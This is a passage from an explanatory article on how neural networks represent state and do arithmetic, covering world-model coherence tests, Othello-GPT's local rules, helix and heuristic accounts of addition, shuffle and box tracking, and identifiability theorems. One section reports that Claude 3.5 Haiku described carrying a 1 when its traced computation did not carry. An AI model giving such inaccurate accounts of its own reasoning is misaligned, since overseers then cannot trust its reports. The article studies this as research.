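Cards with two rides and one ride allow the same next tokens, and only a sequence of two tokens tells them apart. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some such sequence exists for any two states, provided that the automaton has no duplicate states. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on it:

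- Compression: histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. "Refill" and "ride, ride, refill" both leave two rides, so "ride, ride" should be possible after either.
- Distinction: histories that lead to different states should allow different continuations. "Ride, ride" should be possible after "refill" but not after "ride".

Suppose a model gives "refill" a probability of 0.6 and "ride" 0.4 after every history. Its top prediction is always legal. It allows the same continuations everywhere, so it passes the compression test but fails the distinction test. Another model might treat a refill as adding only one ride. It never predicts an illegal token, but it does not allow "ride, ride" after "ride, ride, refill", so it fails the compression test.

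Vafa and colleagues measure distinction by recall and precision. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing sequences that the model also treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of sequences the model treats as distinguishing that really are. They count a model as allowing a sequence if it gives every token in the sequence a probability above 1 per cent.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

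Their main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They generated routes and wrote each one as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer trained on the shortest routes between the end points of real taxi rides, another on the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

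All three transformers gave valid routes between new pairs of places at least 96 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible. The table compares the usual checks with the coherence tests, on which a perfect model scores 1.

| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
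|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Compression is a strict test because a pair of histories fails if the model allows even one of 30 sampled continuations after the first history but not after the second. The scores also depend on the 1 per cent cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01 per cent, the random-walk transformer scored 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for recall, so its compression score of 0.50 at 1 per cent probably makes its map look worse than it is. The other two transformers had a recall of 0.34 or less at every cut-off.

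Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 routes from each transformer and wrote an algorithm to draw the street map those routes implied. The algorithm uses real streets wherever it can and adds a false one only when a route would otherwise be impossible. The random-walk transformer's map had streets that passed over others and streets labelled north-west that ran east. As a control, they put random mistakes into correct routes at the transformer's error rate. This gave a map much closer to the real one, so the transformer's errors were not just random. The sampled routes had random start and end points, which made the task harder than the taxi trips, and only 65 to 80 per cent of them were valid.

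They also added detours by replacing the transformer's choice, with some probability at each step, with a random legal turn. The transformer then continued from there. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest routes average about 39 directions, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of them contain one. About a third of the routes failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. Shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so the training loss never measured the transformer's predictions after one. The random-walk transformer was much larger and was trained on more data, but its size does not explain why it handled detours better.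 The transformer trained on routes with traffic was just as large, and only 3 per cent of its routes were valid when the chance of a detour was 10 per cent.

The two Othello networks from the earlier world-model experiments showed the same contrast. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The one trained on championship games scored zero for compression, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal at a 10 per cent detour rate.

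Vafa and colleagues also tested chat models on puzzles about three people in three seats. They could not read the probabilities of commercial models, so they asked each model whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one possible seating, but its compression score was 0.21. The models tested are now several generations old.

### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

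*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. Its example was the step from Kepler's description of the shapes of planetary orbits to Newton's law, which explains those shapes and applies far more widely.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star, to predict the next coordinates. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. But after fine-tuning on the true gravitational force on a planet at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

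In a larger run they fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. From the transformer's predictions, one search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Five searches on five samples gave five different formulas, none of them physically sensible. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and averaged the two most similar known cases. From its predictions, the search found Newton's law all five times.

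They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the five samples were random draws from the same fine-tuned network's predictions, and a formula search on erratic numbers can easily return a different result each time. It is safer to conclude that no short formula fits those predictions.

The comparison also favours the simple method. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but in the main simulation that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path, so the transformer cannot work it out from the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the transformer two known forces from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the search still returned an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/e^r.

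### What a failed transfer can show

The transformer also did badly when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on simple linear functions of the masses, positions and velocities, so its failure was not limited to force. Failure on force alone could have meant that the network had a good model of Kepler's ellipses and none of Newton's mechanics, because predicting an orbit does not require a force law.

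In one test on Othello, each board was given a random label of 0 or 1, and a network was fine-tuned on 100 labelled game openings. This was repeated 100 times with new labels. A network that generalizes by board should give the same output for two move orders that lead to the same board, and often different outputs for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating move orders that reach the same board alike and 0.62 for separating different boards. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84.

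One reason is that the pretrained network tended to group boards by their legal moves. Its separation score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. This grouping makes sense because next-token training on random games only requires the network to predict which moves are legal.

Yet the same study also found evidence that the transformer learned something useful about the board during pretraining. When fine-tuned to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without pretraining. Editing an Othello network's board representation also changes its moves as the rules require, which would be hard to explain if it had no world model.

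A failed transfer shows that fine-tuning did not build on the state the researchers had in mind. The network's activations may still contain that state alongside other information, such as the legal moves, and a small dataset does not determine which of these fine-tuning will use. Transfer matters most to a developer who wants to reuse a network for science, but interventions are better evidence of how the network makes its original predictions.

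### Local rules in Othello-GPT

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that Othello-GPT works out the board using many independent rules, each limited to a small area. For example, when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, because a move at the edge usually captures its neighbours, but it also applies when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then correct the mistake.

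Other rules compute the legal moves from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. For 75.2 per cent of these, the researchers found a single feed-forward unit that almost perfectly detects either the pattern or a small group of patterns allowing the same move. Some units respond mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corners are rarely legal early in a game.

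Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, a series of at most four yes/no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the unit responds. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in response for 913 of the 2,048 units. Replacing these units with their trees only slightly reduced the accuracy of the network's moves, but removing the units reduced it sharply.

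Singh and colleagues then switched off the units that matched one pattern. For squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with only 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern did. The units therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but the network could still predict the move in most positions, so it must have other mechanisms that the trees miss.

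### How local rules can add up to a board

The network uses local rules to compute the board representation in its activations, so the rules and the representation don't conflict. Suppose two rules push the reading for a square towards "theirs" by 2 and 1.5, and another pushes it towards "mine" by 1. The sum is 2.5 towards "theirs". A probe reads that sum, and later units use it to find legal moves. If researchers edit the sum, the moves change, regardless of which rules produced the sum.

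A transformer is badly suited to replaying a game move by move, though that would be a tidier method. To know which discs move 21 flips, a program needs the board after move 20. A game can last 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Commenters on the interim report pointed out that a layer also cannot use its own results from earlier positions to compute the same thing at a later one. The network therefore has to work on many moves at once, using partly processed information. One commenter noted that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and that a list of rules with a short description might deserve to be called an algorithm.

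The coherence tests support this view, since an Othello network trained on random games passed them almost perfectly. A bundle of rules can behave like a consistent map if the rules cover nearly every case. The interim report suggests that the rules may fail on rare boards, which would explain the few illegal moves that Othello-GPT makes. The researchers had not tested this explanation, and they could not rule out that the network has also learned a compact algorithm.

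### Training on more than the next token

If next-token prediction does too little to make a network track the state, developers can change the objective, for example to multi-token prediction, in which the network predicts several future tokens at every position. In the travel card example, suppose each token is chosen at random from the legal ones. With one or two rides left, the next token is "ride" with probability 0.5. The token after that is "ride" with probability 0.5 if the card has two rides but 0.25 if it has one, so a network must distinguish these states to predict both tokens accurately.

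Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that multi-token prediction also makes the activations of histories that share a future more similar. They trained small transformers to find routes on graphs with 100 nodes and compared histories with the same destination and the same next position. On street-like graphs, the similarity of the activations was 0.22 after next-token training and 0.32 after training on four tokens, still far from 1, which would mean identical direction. Histories with nothing in common scored 0.03 in both cases.

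Zhong and colleagues also found that training a model to predict two steps ahead can strengthen steps that never occur in the data. They showed this in a tiny linear model whose data contained only the paths A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, the model also strengthened A→D and B→C. They added penalties that keep each multi-step prediction close to the activations the network later produces and to the embedding of the correct token. With these penalties, similarity on the street-like graphs rose to 0.38, and they report that the method also made transformers more robust on the Manhattan taxi routes.

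Next-latent prediction works on the activations directly. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network that receives the transformer's final activations at one position and the next token, and has to predict the final activations at the next position. In outline, the loss is

next-token loss + λ₁ × error in the predicted activations + λ₂ × error in the token probabilities they imply

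where λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. The small network cannot look back at earlier tokens, so the activations must contain whatever matters later. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both the next-token and the next-activation predictions are exactly right, the activations are a belief state in the broad sense that they hold everything in the history that helps to predict the future. Next-token prediction alone does not guarantee this, because attention can look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them.

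The theorem does more to explain why activations would distinguish different states than why they would merge histories that lead to the same state. Under their definition, a complete record of the history also counts as a belief state, so two such histories could still have different activations. Any merging must come from the activations' limited size or from simpler activations being easier to predict. Teoh and colleagues report more compact representations and better results than ordinary training on world-modelling, planning and language tasks.

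Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, argue that predicting the next state well is not enough to make a model that can run forward on its own outputs. They mainly criticize methods for images and time series that learn only the average next state. Suppose each value is the square of the previous one plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Starting from 0, the average next value is 0, and squaring that gives a prediction of 0 for the value after it. The true average is 1, because the second step squares the noise from the first.

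Prediction error can grow with distance even when a model fits a series almost perfectly. On a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, one model learned a coefficient of 0.9001. Its squared error was 0.998 one step ahead and 5.10 sixteen steps ahead. The true coefficient also gives 5.10 at sixteen steps, so the increase comes from noise that no model could predict. A model that also learned the size of the noise could still simulate the series correctly.

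Hidden information is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues simulated a rotating point and showed the model only one of its two coordinates. When the model received only the current value, its error sixteen steps ahead was 0.778. The error fell to 0.056 when it received the last eight values, even though training still scored only one step at a time. Giving the model an input from which it could recover the state mattered more than training it on a longer horizon.

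These objections apply only partly to the transformers that Teoh and colleagues trained. Their small network receives the next token, and the tokens determine the transformer's activations, so there is no noise to average away. The activations can also depend on the whole history. But the theorem assumes exact predictions, and real predictions have errors that can build up over many steps.

A transformer trained only on shortest routes gets no direct practice at recovering from a wrong turn, whichever of these losses it uses. In the taxi experiment, training on random walks provided that practice without changing the objective.

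## How language models do arithmetic and track changing states

Most of the networks described so far learned from data that researchers generated for a single task. Language models learn addition from sums scattered through ordinary text, and the training loss scores the answer to a sum like any other token. Researchers therefore had to examine activations to find out how the models add, and three groups have given quite different accounts.

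### Neurons that respond to number patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models neither memorize the answers to arithmetic problems nor compute them with a general algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights, without any extra training on arithmetic. The prompts were problems such as "226 − 68 =", with each number small enough to be a single token.

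Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the middle and late feed-forward layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of these layers were enough for correct answers. Many of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the logits of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion weights responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180.

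A few such neurons can together pick out an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose the neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, and three made-up neurons each add 1 to the logits of a different group: even numbers, numbers from 140 to 160, and numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The right answer, 158, gets a total of 4, and every other number gets 3 or less.

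Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They listed several kinds of pattern and matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one. A match required only a 60 per cent overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those that fitted the pattern. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one kind of pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

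The neurons also developed gradually. In Pythia-6.9B, the researchers found the same kind of mechanism at every stage they checked, from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. They saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, whereas the small transformers memorized sums before they grokked.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. In all three, nine quantities describe much of what the activations contain about a number a. One is a itself, and the others are a cosine and a sine for each of four periods T:

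cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalized helix, because a point that moves along a line while going around a circle traces a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating the helix, as small transformers do in the clock algorithm. The table shows how this would work for 36 + 59.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Sums from 0 to 198 that fit |
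|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

Without its straight part, the helix could not distinguish 95 from 195. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit the decimal numbers in the training text. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly for the same reason, so that period is their assumption.

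To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they copied the first number's activations from one sum into another. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original sum's answer by 8.34. Copying in the helix's approximation of the activations instead raised it by 7.21, and copying in a standard compression of the activations to nine numbers raised it by 6.13. On multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the compression (5.16 against 6.65), so GPT-J probably represents numbers in other ways too.

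Attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the feed-forward layers combine the two helices, so they could not confirm that the model rotates one by the other. They found that the sum's helix mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

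### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for its feed-forward layers with 30 million features, many of which respond to something a person can name. They then traced which features led to the answer on a particular prompt. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

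1. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
3. The two results combine. The numbers ending in 5 closest to 92 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the nearest.

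The features that combine two properties of the inputs work like entries in a lookup table. The model needs them because a single neuron cannot respond to every pair of numbers with a given sum without also responding to other pairs. A neuron adds up what it receives from each number and responds if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it responds to 36 + 59 and 37 + 58, which both equal 95. Then it must also respond to 36 + 58 or 37 + 59, which equal 94 and 96. These two pairs contain the same four numbers, so the neuron's totals for them add up to the same amount as its totals for the first two, and at least one must be above the threshold.

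The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, whose last digit matches the lookup table's entry for 9 + 9.

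### The model's explanation of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers found that the model had used the same two paths in this conversation as before. The explanation is partly right, because the model has memorized the sum of 6 and 9, but they found no step in which it carried a 1.

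A language model's description of how it adds two numbers may not match how it computes the sum. One proposed explanation is that it learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by training on the answers. People who explain how they added two numbers usually describe carrying, so a model can have a low training loss on such explanations by describing carrying, even if it adds another way. Its account of how it works is therefore weak evidence of what it computes.

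### Whether the three accounts conflict

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Nikankin and colleagues, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement between them. But they looked at different parts of the computation. The helix describes how a model represents a number, and the heuristics describe when individual neurons respond. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 can respond only to sums with certain last digits, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a heuristic.

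Kantamneni and Tegmark's own neuron analysis supports this reading. When they ablated all but the most influential 1 per cent of GPT-J's feed-forward neurons, the model still answered 80 per cent of the test sums correctly. They then replaced the remaining neurons' inputs with sums of waves in a, b and a + b, which preserved about 75 per cent of the performance. If both figures apply to the same neurons, GPT-J would keep about 60 per cent of its correct answers with only those neurons and the wave inputs.

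The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are consistent with a helix. The last digit depends on the short periods, and the rough size could come from the straight line and the period of 100. But this compares different models and methods, and nobody has shown that Haiku's features use a helix.

| Account | What it describes | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | the patterns that neurons respond to | 96% of performance by their measure, on problems the models already solve |
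| Kantamneni and Tegmark | the way models represent numbers | about 75% of the performance of GPT-J's most influential neurons |
| Lindsey and colleagues | the path from one prompt to its answer | the main steps for individual sums |

Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons carry out a shared procedure. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one algorithm. I don't think the patching results settle this, because neurons that follow separate rules would also have to read the numbers from the activations. Evidence of how the two helices become one could settle it, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step.

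Later work has not produced a unified account either. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research into algorithmic and heuristic groups and tries to connect them, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding as an open problem.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives a clearer comparison with small transformers. It studied how Llama-3.1-8B calculates with days, months and hours, an everyday form of modular addition. Transformers trained only on modular addition never need the ordinary sum, but Llama computes it first. To find the month six months after August, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The study traced the addition to 28 neurons that the model uses for all three kinds of problem. A model that has learned ordinary addition from text can reuse it, which may be why it does not learn a separate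 method for each cycle. The study does not claim that other models work the same way.

### Two ways to follow a shuffle

To follow a story or a game, a model has to track things that change. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this with shuffles of three or five objects. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 reorderings, with a loss on the arrangement after each one. Some of the models had already been trained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights.

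Updating the arrangement move by move would take far too many layers, as with Othello games, and Li and colleagues found no sign that any model did this. Every model they analysed in detail appeared to use one of two other methods.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring moves before it works out the arrangement. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and the moves are "swap the first two", "swap the last two", "swap the first two" and "swap the last two". Following them one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. The associative algorithm instead combines the moves into two pairs, each of which moves the first object to the end. Doing that twice also gives CAB. Each layer doubles the number of moves combined at a position, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves, because 2⁷ is 128.

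The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Three objects can be in six orders, but an even number of swaps from ABC can lead only to ABC, BCA or CAB. Knowing the parity therefore halves the possible orders, and the model then chooses among the rest by combining moves much as in the associative algorithm. In models that use this algorithm, Li and colleagues found attention heads in early layers that attend to parity-changing moves.

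Probes and patching distinguished the two types. A linear probe could read the parity from the early layers of parity-associative models, but in associative models it could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all. Li and colleagues caution that a model using either algorithm should produce the matching results, but that the results don't prove a model uses it, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated.

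Both types of model were accurate up to about the length of the training sequences, but their accuracy fell steeply beyond some length. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did. At some lengths where the parity-associative models got the arrangement wrong, they still got the parity right, so their errors came from the step that chooses among arrangements with the same parity.

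Models with the same architecture and starting weights sometimes learned different algorithms when only the order of the training data changed. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between an associative algorithm and a parity-associative one. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative one if not. Model size made little difference.

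Models trained with the same final loss function could learn different algorithms depending on what they were trained to do first. Models first trained to predict the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models first trained on next-token prediction, on artificial documents with a simple topic structure, always learned the associative algorithm. Next-token prediction on random sequences had no such effect.

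### Objects in boxes

Models trained only on text may track changes differently. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B without further training. The prompts described the contents of seven boxes, then listed changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model had to complete a sentence about what one box contained.

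Tang and colleagues trained probes on CodeLlama's activations at the last word before the answer. Probes for the location of every object mentioned in the prompt were less than 30 per cent accurate (chance is about 12 per cent). Probes for whether an object was in the box the question asks about were nearly 90 per cent accurate (chance is 50 per cent). The model therefore seems to gather information about one box when the question comes, instead of keeping an up-to-date record of all the boxes. The layers also did not work through the changes in order.

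This differs from both algorithms for shuffles. Tang and colleagues suspect that the explicit names matter, because a model can look back for the objects and boxes that the text mentions. The training objective may also matter, since Li and colleagues' loss scored the arrangement after every move, while ordinary text rarely requires a model to state every box's contents after every change.

When an object is removed from a box in the text, the models mark the object's name, which makes them less likely to name that object later, whichever box the question is about. The original test could not reveal this because each kind of object appeared in only one box. If the only jar was in Box 2, making "jar" a less likely answer for every box gave the same correct result as removing the jar from Box 2 alone.

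Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict errors that the original test had missed. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out an object because of an earlier removal.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
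| The text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark at a single layer restored the missing object in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures in the first two situations. It worked less well in the third, where the model also has to get the order of the changes right. The larger model almost never made the third error.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion weights can follow objects and people through stories, and that large enough models do so more accurately than people. The study measured the models' answers and probabilities, not how the models computed them.

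### How much of a model these studies cover

None of these studies gives a figure for a language model's behaviour as a whole. The 96 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues report applies to short problems that the models already answer correctly, each with two single-token numbers. Models that split numbers into digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, must need extra steps to combine the digits, so the way text is divided into tokens can change how a model adds.

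The 2026 studies that identified a mechanism used models released in 2024 or earlier, and the largest of these models had 70 billion weights. Lindsey and colleagues came closest to studying a commercial model in general use. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and say that even when it succeeds, it captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

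## What a low loss does settle about the inside of a network

Networks with nearly the same loss can add numbers, track shuffles and represent game boards in different ways, but a low loss still rules out some internal arrangements. Researchers have proved a few of these limits. Others are regularities they find in trained networks without being sure of the cause.

### Distinctions that a network must keep

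Suppose two contexts occur equally often. The next word is "yes" with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.5 after the second, and otherwise it is "no". If a network's final vector is the same for both contexts, its prediction must be the same too. Its best choice is to give "yes" the average probability, 0.7. Its expected loss is then higher than if it predicted the true probabilities, by 0.116 nats on the first context and 0.087 on the second, or 0.102 on average.

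*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves in general that if a network merges contexts with different next-token distributions, its loss exceeds the minimum by the average KL divergence between each context's true distribution and the average distribution of its merged group. A network with the lowest possible loss must therefore keep such contexts apart.

Real networks only come near the minimum loss, and merging two contexts raises the loss less when those contexts are rare. If the two contexts above make up one in 10,000 positions in the text, merging them adds only about 0.00001 to the average loss. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a network makes common distinctions but weak evidence that it makes rare ones.

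The proof covers only distinctions that affect the next token. A recurrent network, like the grid walkers, must also keep in memory whatever it needs for later predictions, while a transformer can recompute that information from the earlier tokens.

### Equal predictions and linear maps

Language models usually compute their probabilities in the same way. The network turns a context x into a final vector f(x) with M numbers. Each token y has its own vector g(y), and its logit is f(x)·g(y). Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models give the same probabilities in every context, and their token vectors are varied enough, then

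f′(x) = A f(x)

where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every context. Statisticians call a result of this kind identifiability, because the probabilities identify the representation, here up to a linear map. The proof is short:

1. In a softmax, the logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, (g(y₁) − g(y₀))·f(x).
2. Two models with equal probabilities have equal log ratios, so this product is the same in both.
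3. Take M pairs of tokens whose difference vectors point in independent directions. They give M equations for the M numbers in f(x), so each model's final vector is a fixed linear function of the same log ratios.

For example, suppose M is 2 and the log ratios for two pairs of tokens are 2 and 3. If the first model's difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its final vector must be (2, 3). If the second model's are (2, 0) and (1, 1), its final vector must be (1, 2). With these difference vectors, the same matrix turns the first model's final vector into the second's, whatever the log ratios are.

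The condition on variety requires at least M + 1 tokens, and language models have many times that number. The result covers only the final vector, which is determined because it is the list of log ratios in other coordinates. The proof does not constrain the layers that compute that vector.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers were more closely related by linear maps than three earlier layers were. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the four models have vectors of different lengths and do not make identical predictions.

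*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models with vectors of different lengths and to models that fail the condition on variety. Suppose the final vector has three numbers, but the token vectors differ only in the first two. The third number then has no effect on any probability, so it could depend on the context in any way. The paper proves that equal predictions fix the part of the vector that affects the output, up to a linear map, and leave the rest undetermined.

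This helps to explain why similar linear patterns appear in many language models. In some, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that affects the output, this holds exactly when

log [p(easy) / p(easiest)] = β × log [p(lucky) / p(luckiest)]

in every context, for some constant β. The pattern is then a fact about the probabilities, so either all models with the same probabilities have it or none do. Finding it in one model gives no evidence about how that model reaches its predictions.

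Trained models never meet the theorem's main condition exactly. Marconato and colleagues point out that a softmax gives every sequence a nonzero probability, while many sequences never occur in real text, so no softmax model can match the true distribution perfectly. The useful question is what follows when two models' predictions are nearly equal.

### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two models can make nearly the same predictions even though their final vectors differ greatly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows this by constructing pairs of image classifiers. In a simple version, one model gives each label a direction on a circle and gives each image a vector close to the direction of its label. The other model puts the labels in a different order around the circle and moves the images with them.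 A linear map can turn, stretch or flip a circle, but it cannot reorder the points on it, so it cannot convert one model's vectors into the other's.

Both models choose the same label for every image and differ only in how they rank the wrong ones. As the label vectors get longer and the images' vectors stay the same, the probabilities of the wrong labels shrink towards zero, and so does the KL divergence between the models. The table gives results from one such construction. A linear similarity of 1 means that a linear map relates the two sets of vectors.

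| Length of the label vectors | KL divergence | Linear similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

This is because the KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outcomes, while the linear map depends on their log ratios. Suppose one model gives a wrong label a probability of one in a million, and another gives it one in a trillion. The log ratio of the right label to the wrong one is 13.8 in the first model and 27.6 in the second, but the KL divergence of the second from the first is only about 0.00001. Language models are similar because often only a few next tokens are plausible.

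Nielsen and colleagues also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with final vectors of only two numbers. Two of these classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed images of trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The linear similarity between the two classifiers was 0.55. They are a better example of equal losses than of nearly equal predictions, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Two numbers is also unusually few for ten classes.

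Nielsen and colleagues could prove a guarantee by using a stricter measure of distance, based on how the log probabilities vary. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the length of the representation vectors and 1 is the largest possible difference. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, the guarantee is informative only when ε is below 0.0005, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much too far apart for it to apply. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar predictions and more similar final vectors. This suggests that larger networks have an inductive bias that makes them more alike than the loss alone requires.

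In a theoretical preprint, Hong proves by construction that a network can predict every token perfectly while its final vector drifts at random in the directions that the output layer ignores. The drift is harmless in ordinary text generation, where the model feeds back only the token it chose. Some newer methods also feed the vector itself back for several steps without producing a token. In Hong's constructed case, the error in predicting this vector grows in proportion to the number of steps. Hong did not measure whether trained models have this drift.

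### What success at long goals implies

We can judge a network that acts by whether it reaches its goals, which is more informative than a next-token loss. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone can recover a world model from the choices of an agent that does well enough at many long goals. People use "world model" for many kinds of model, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken, so a representation of the current Othello board would not be enough.

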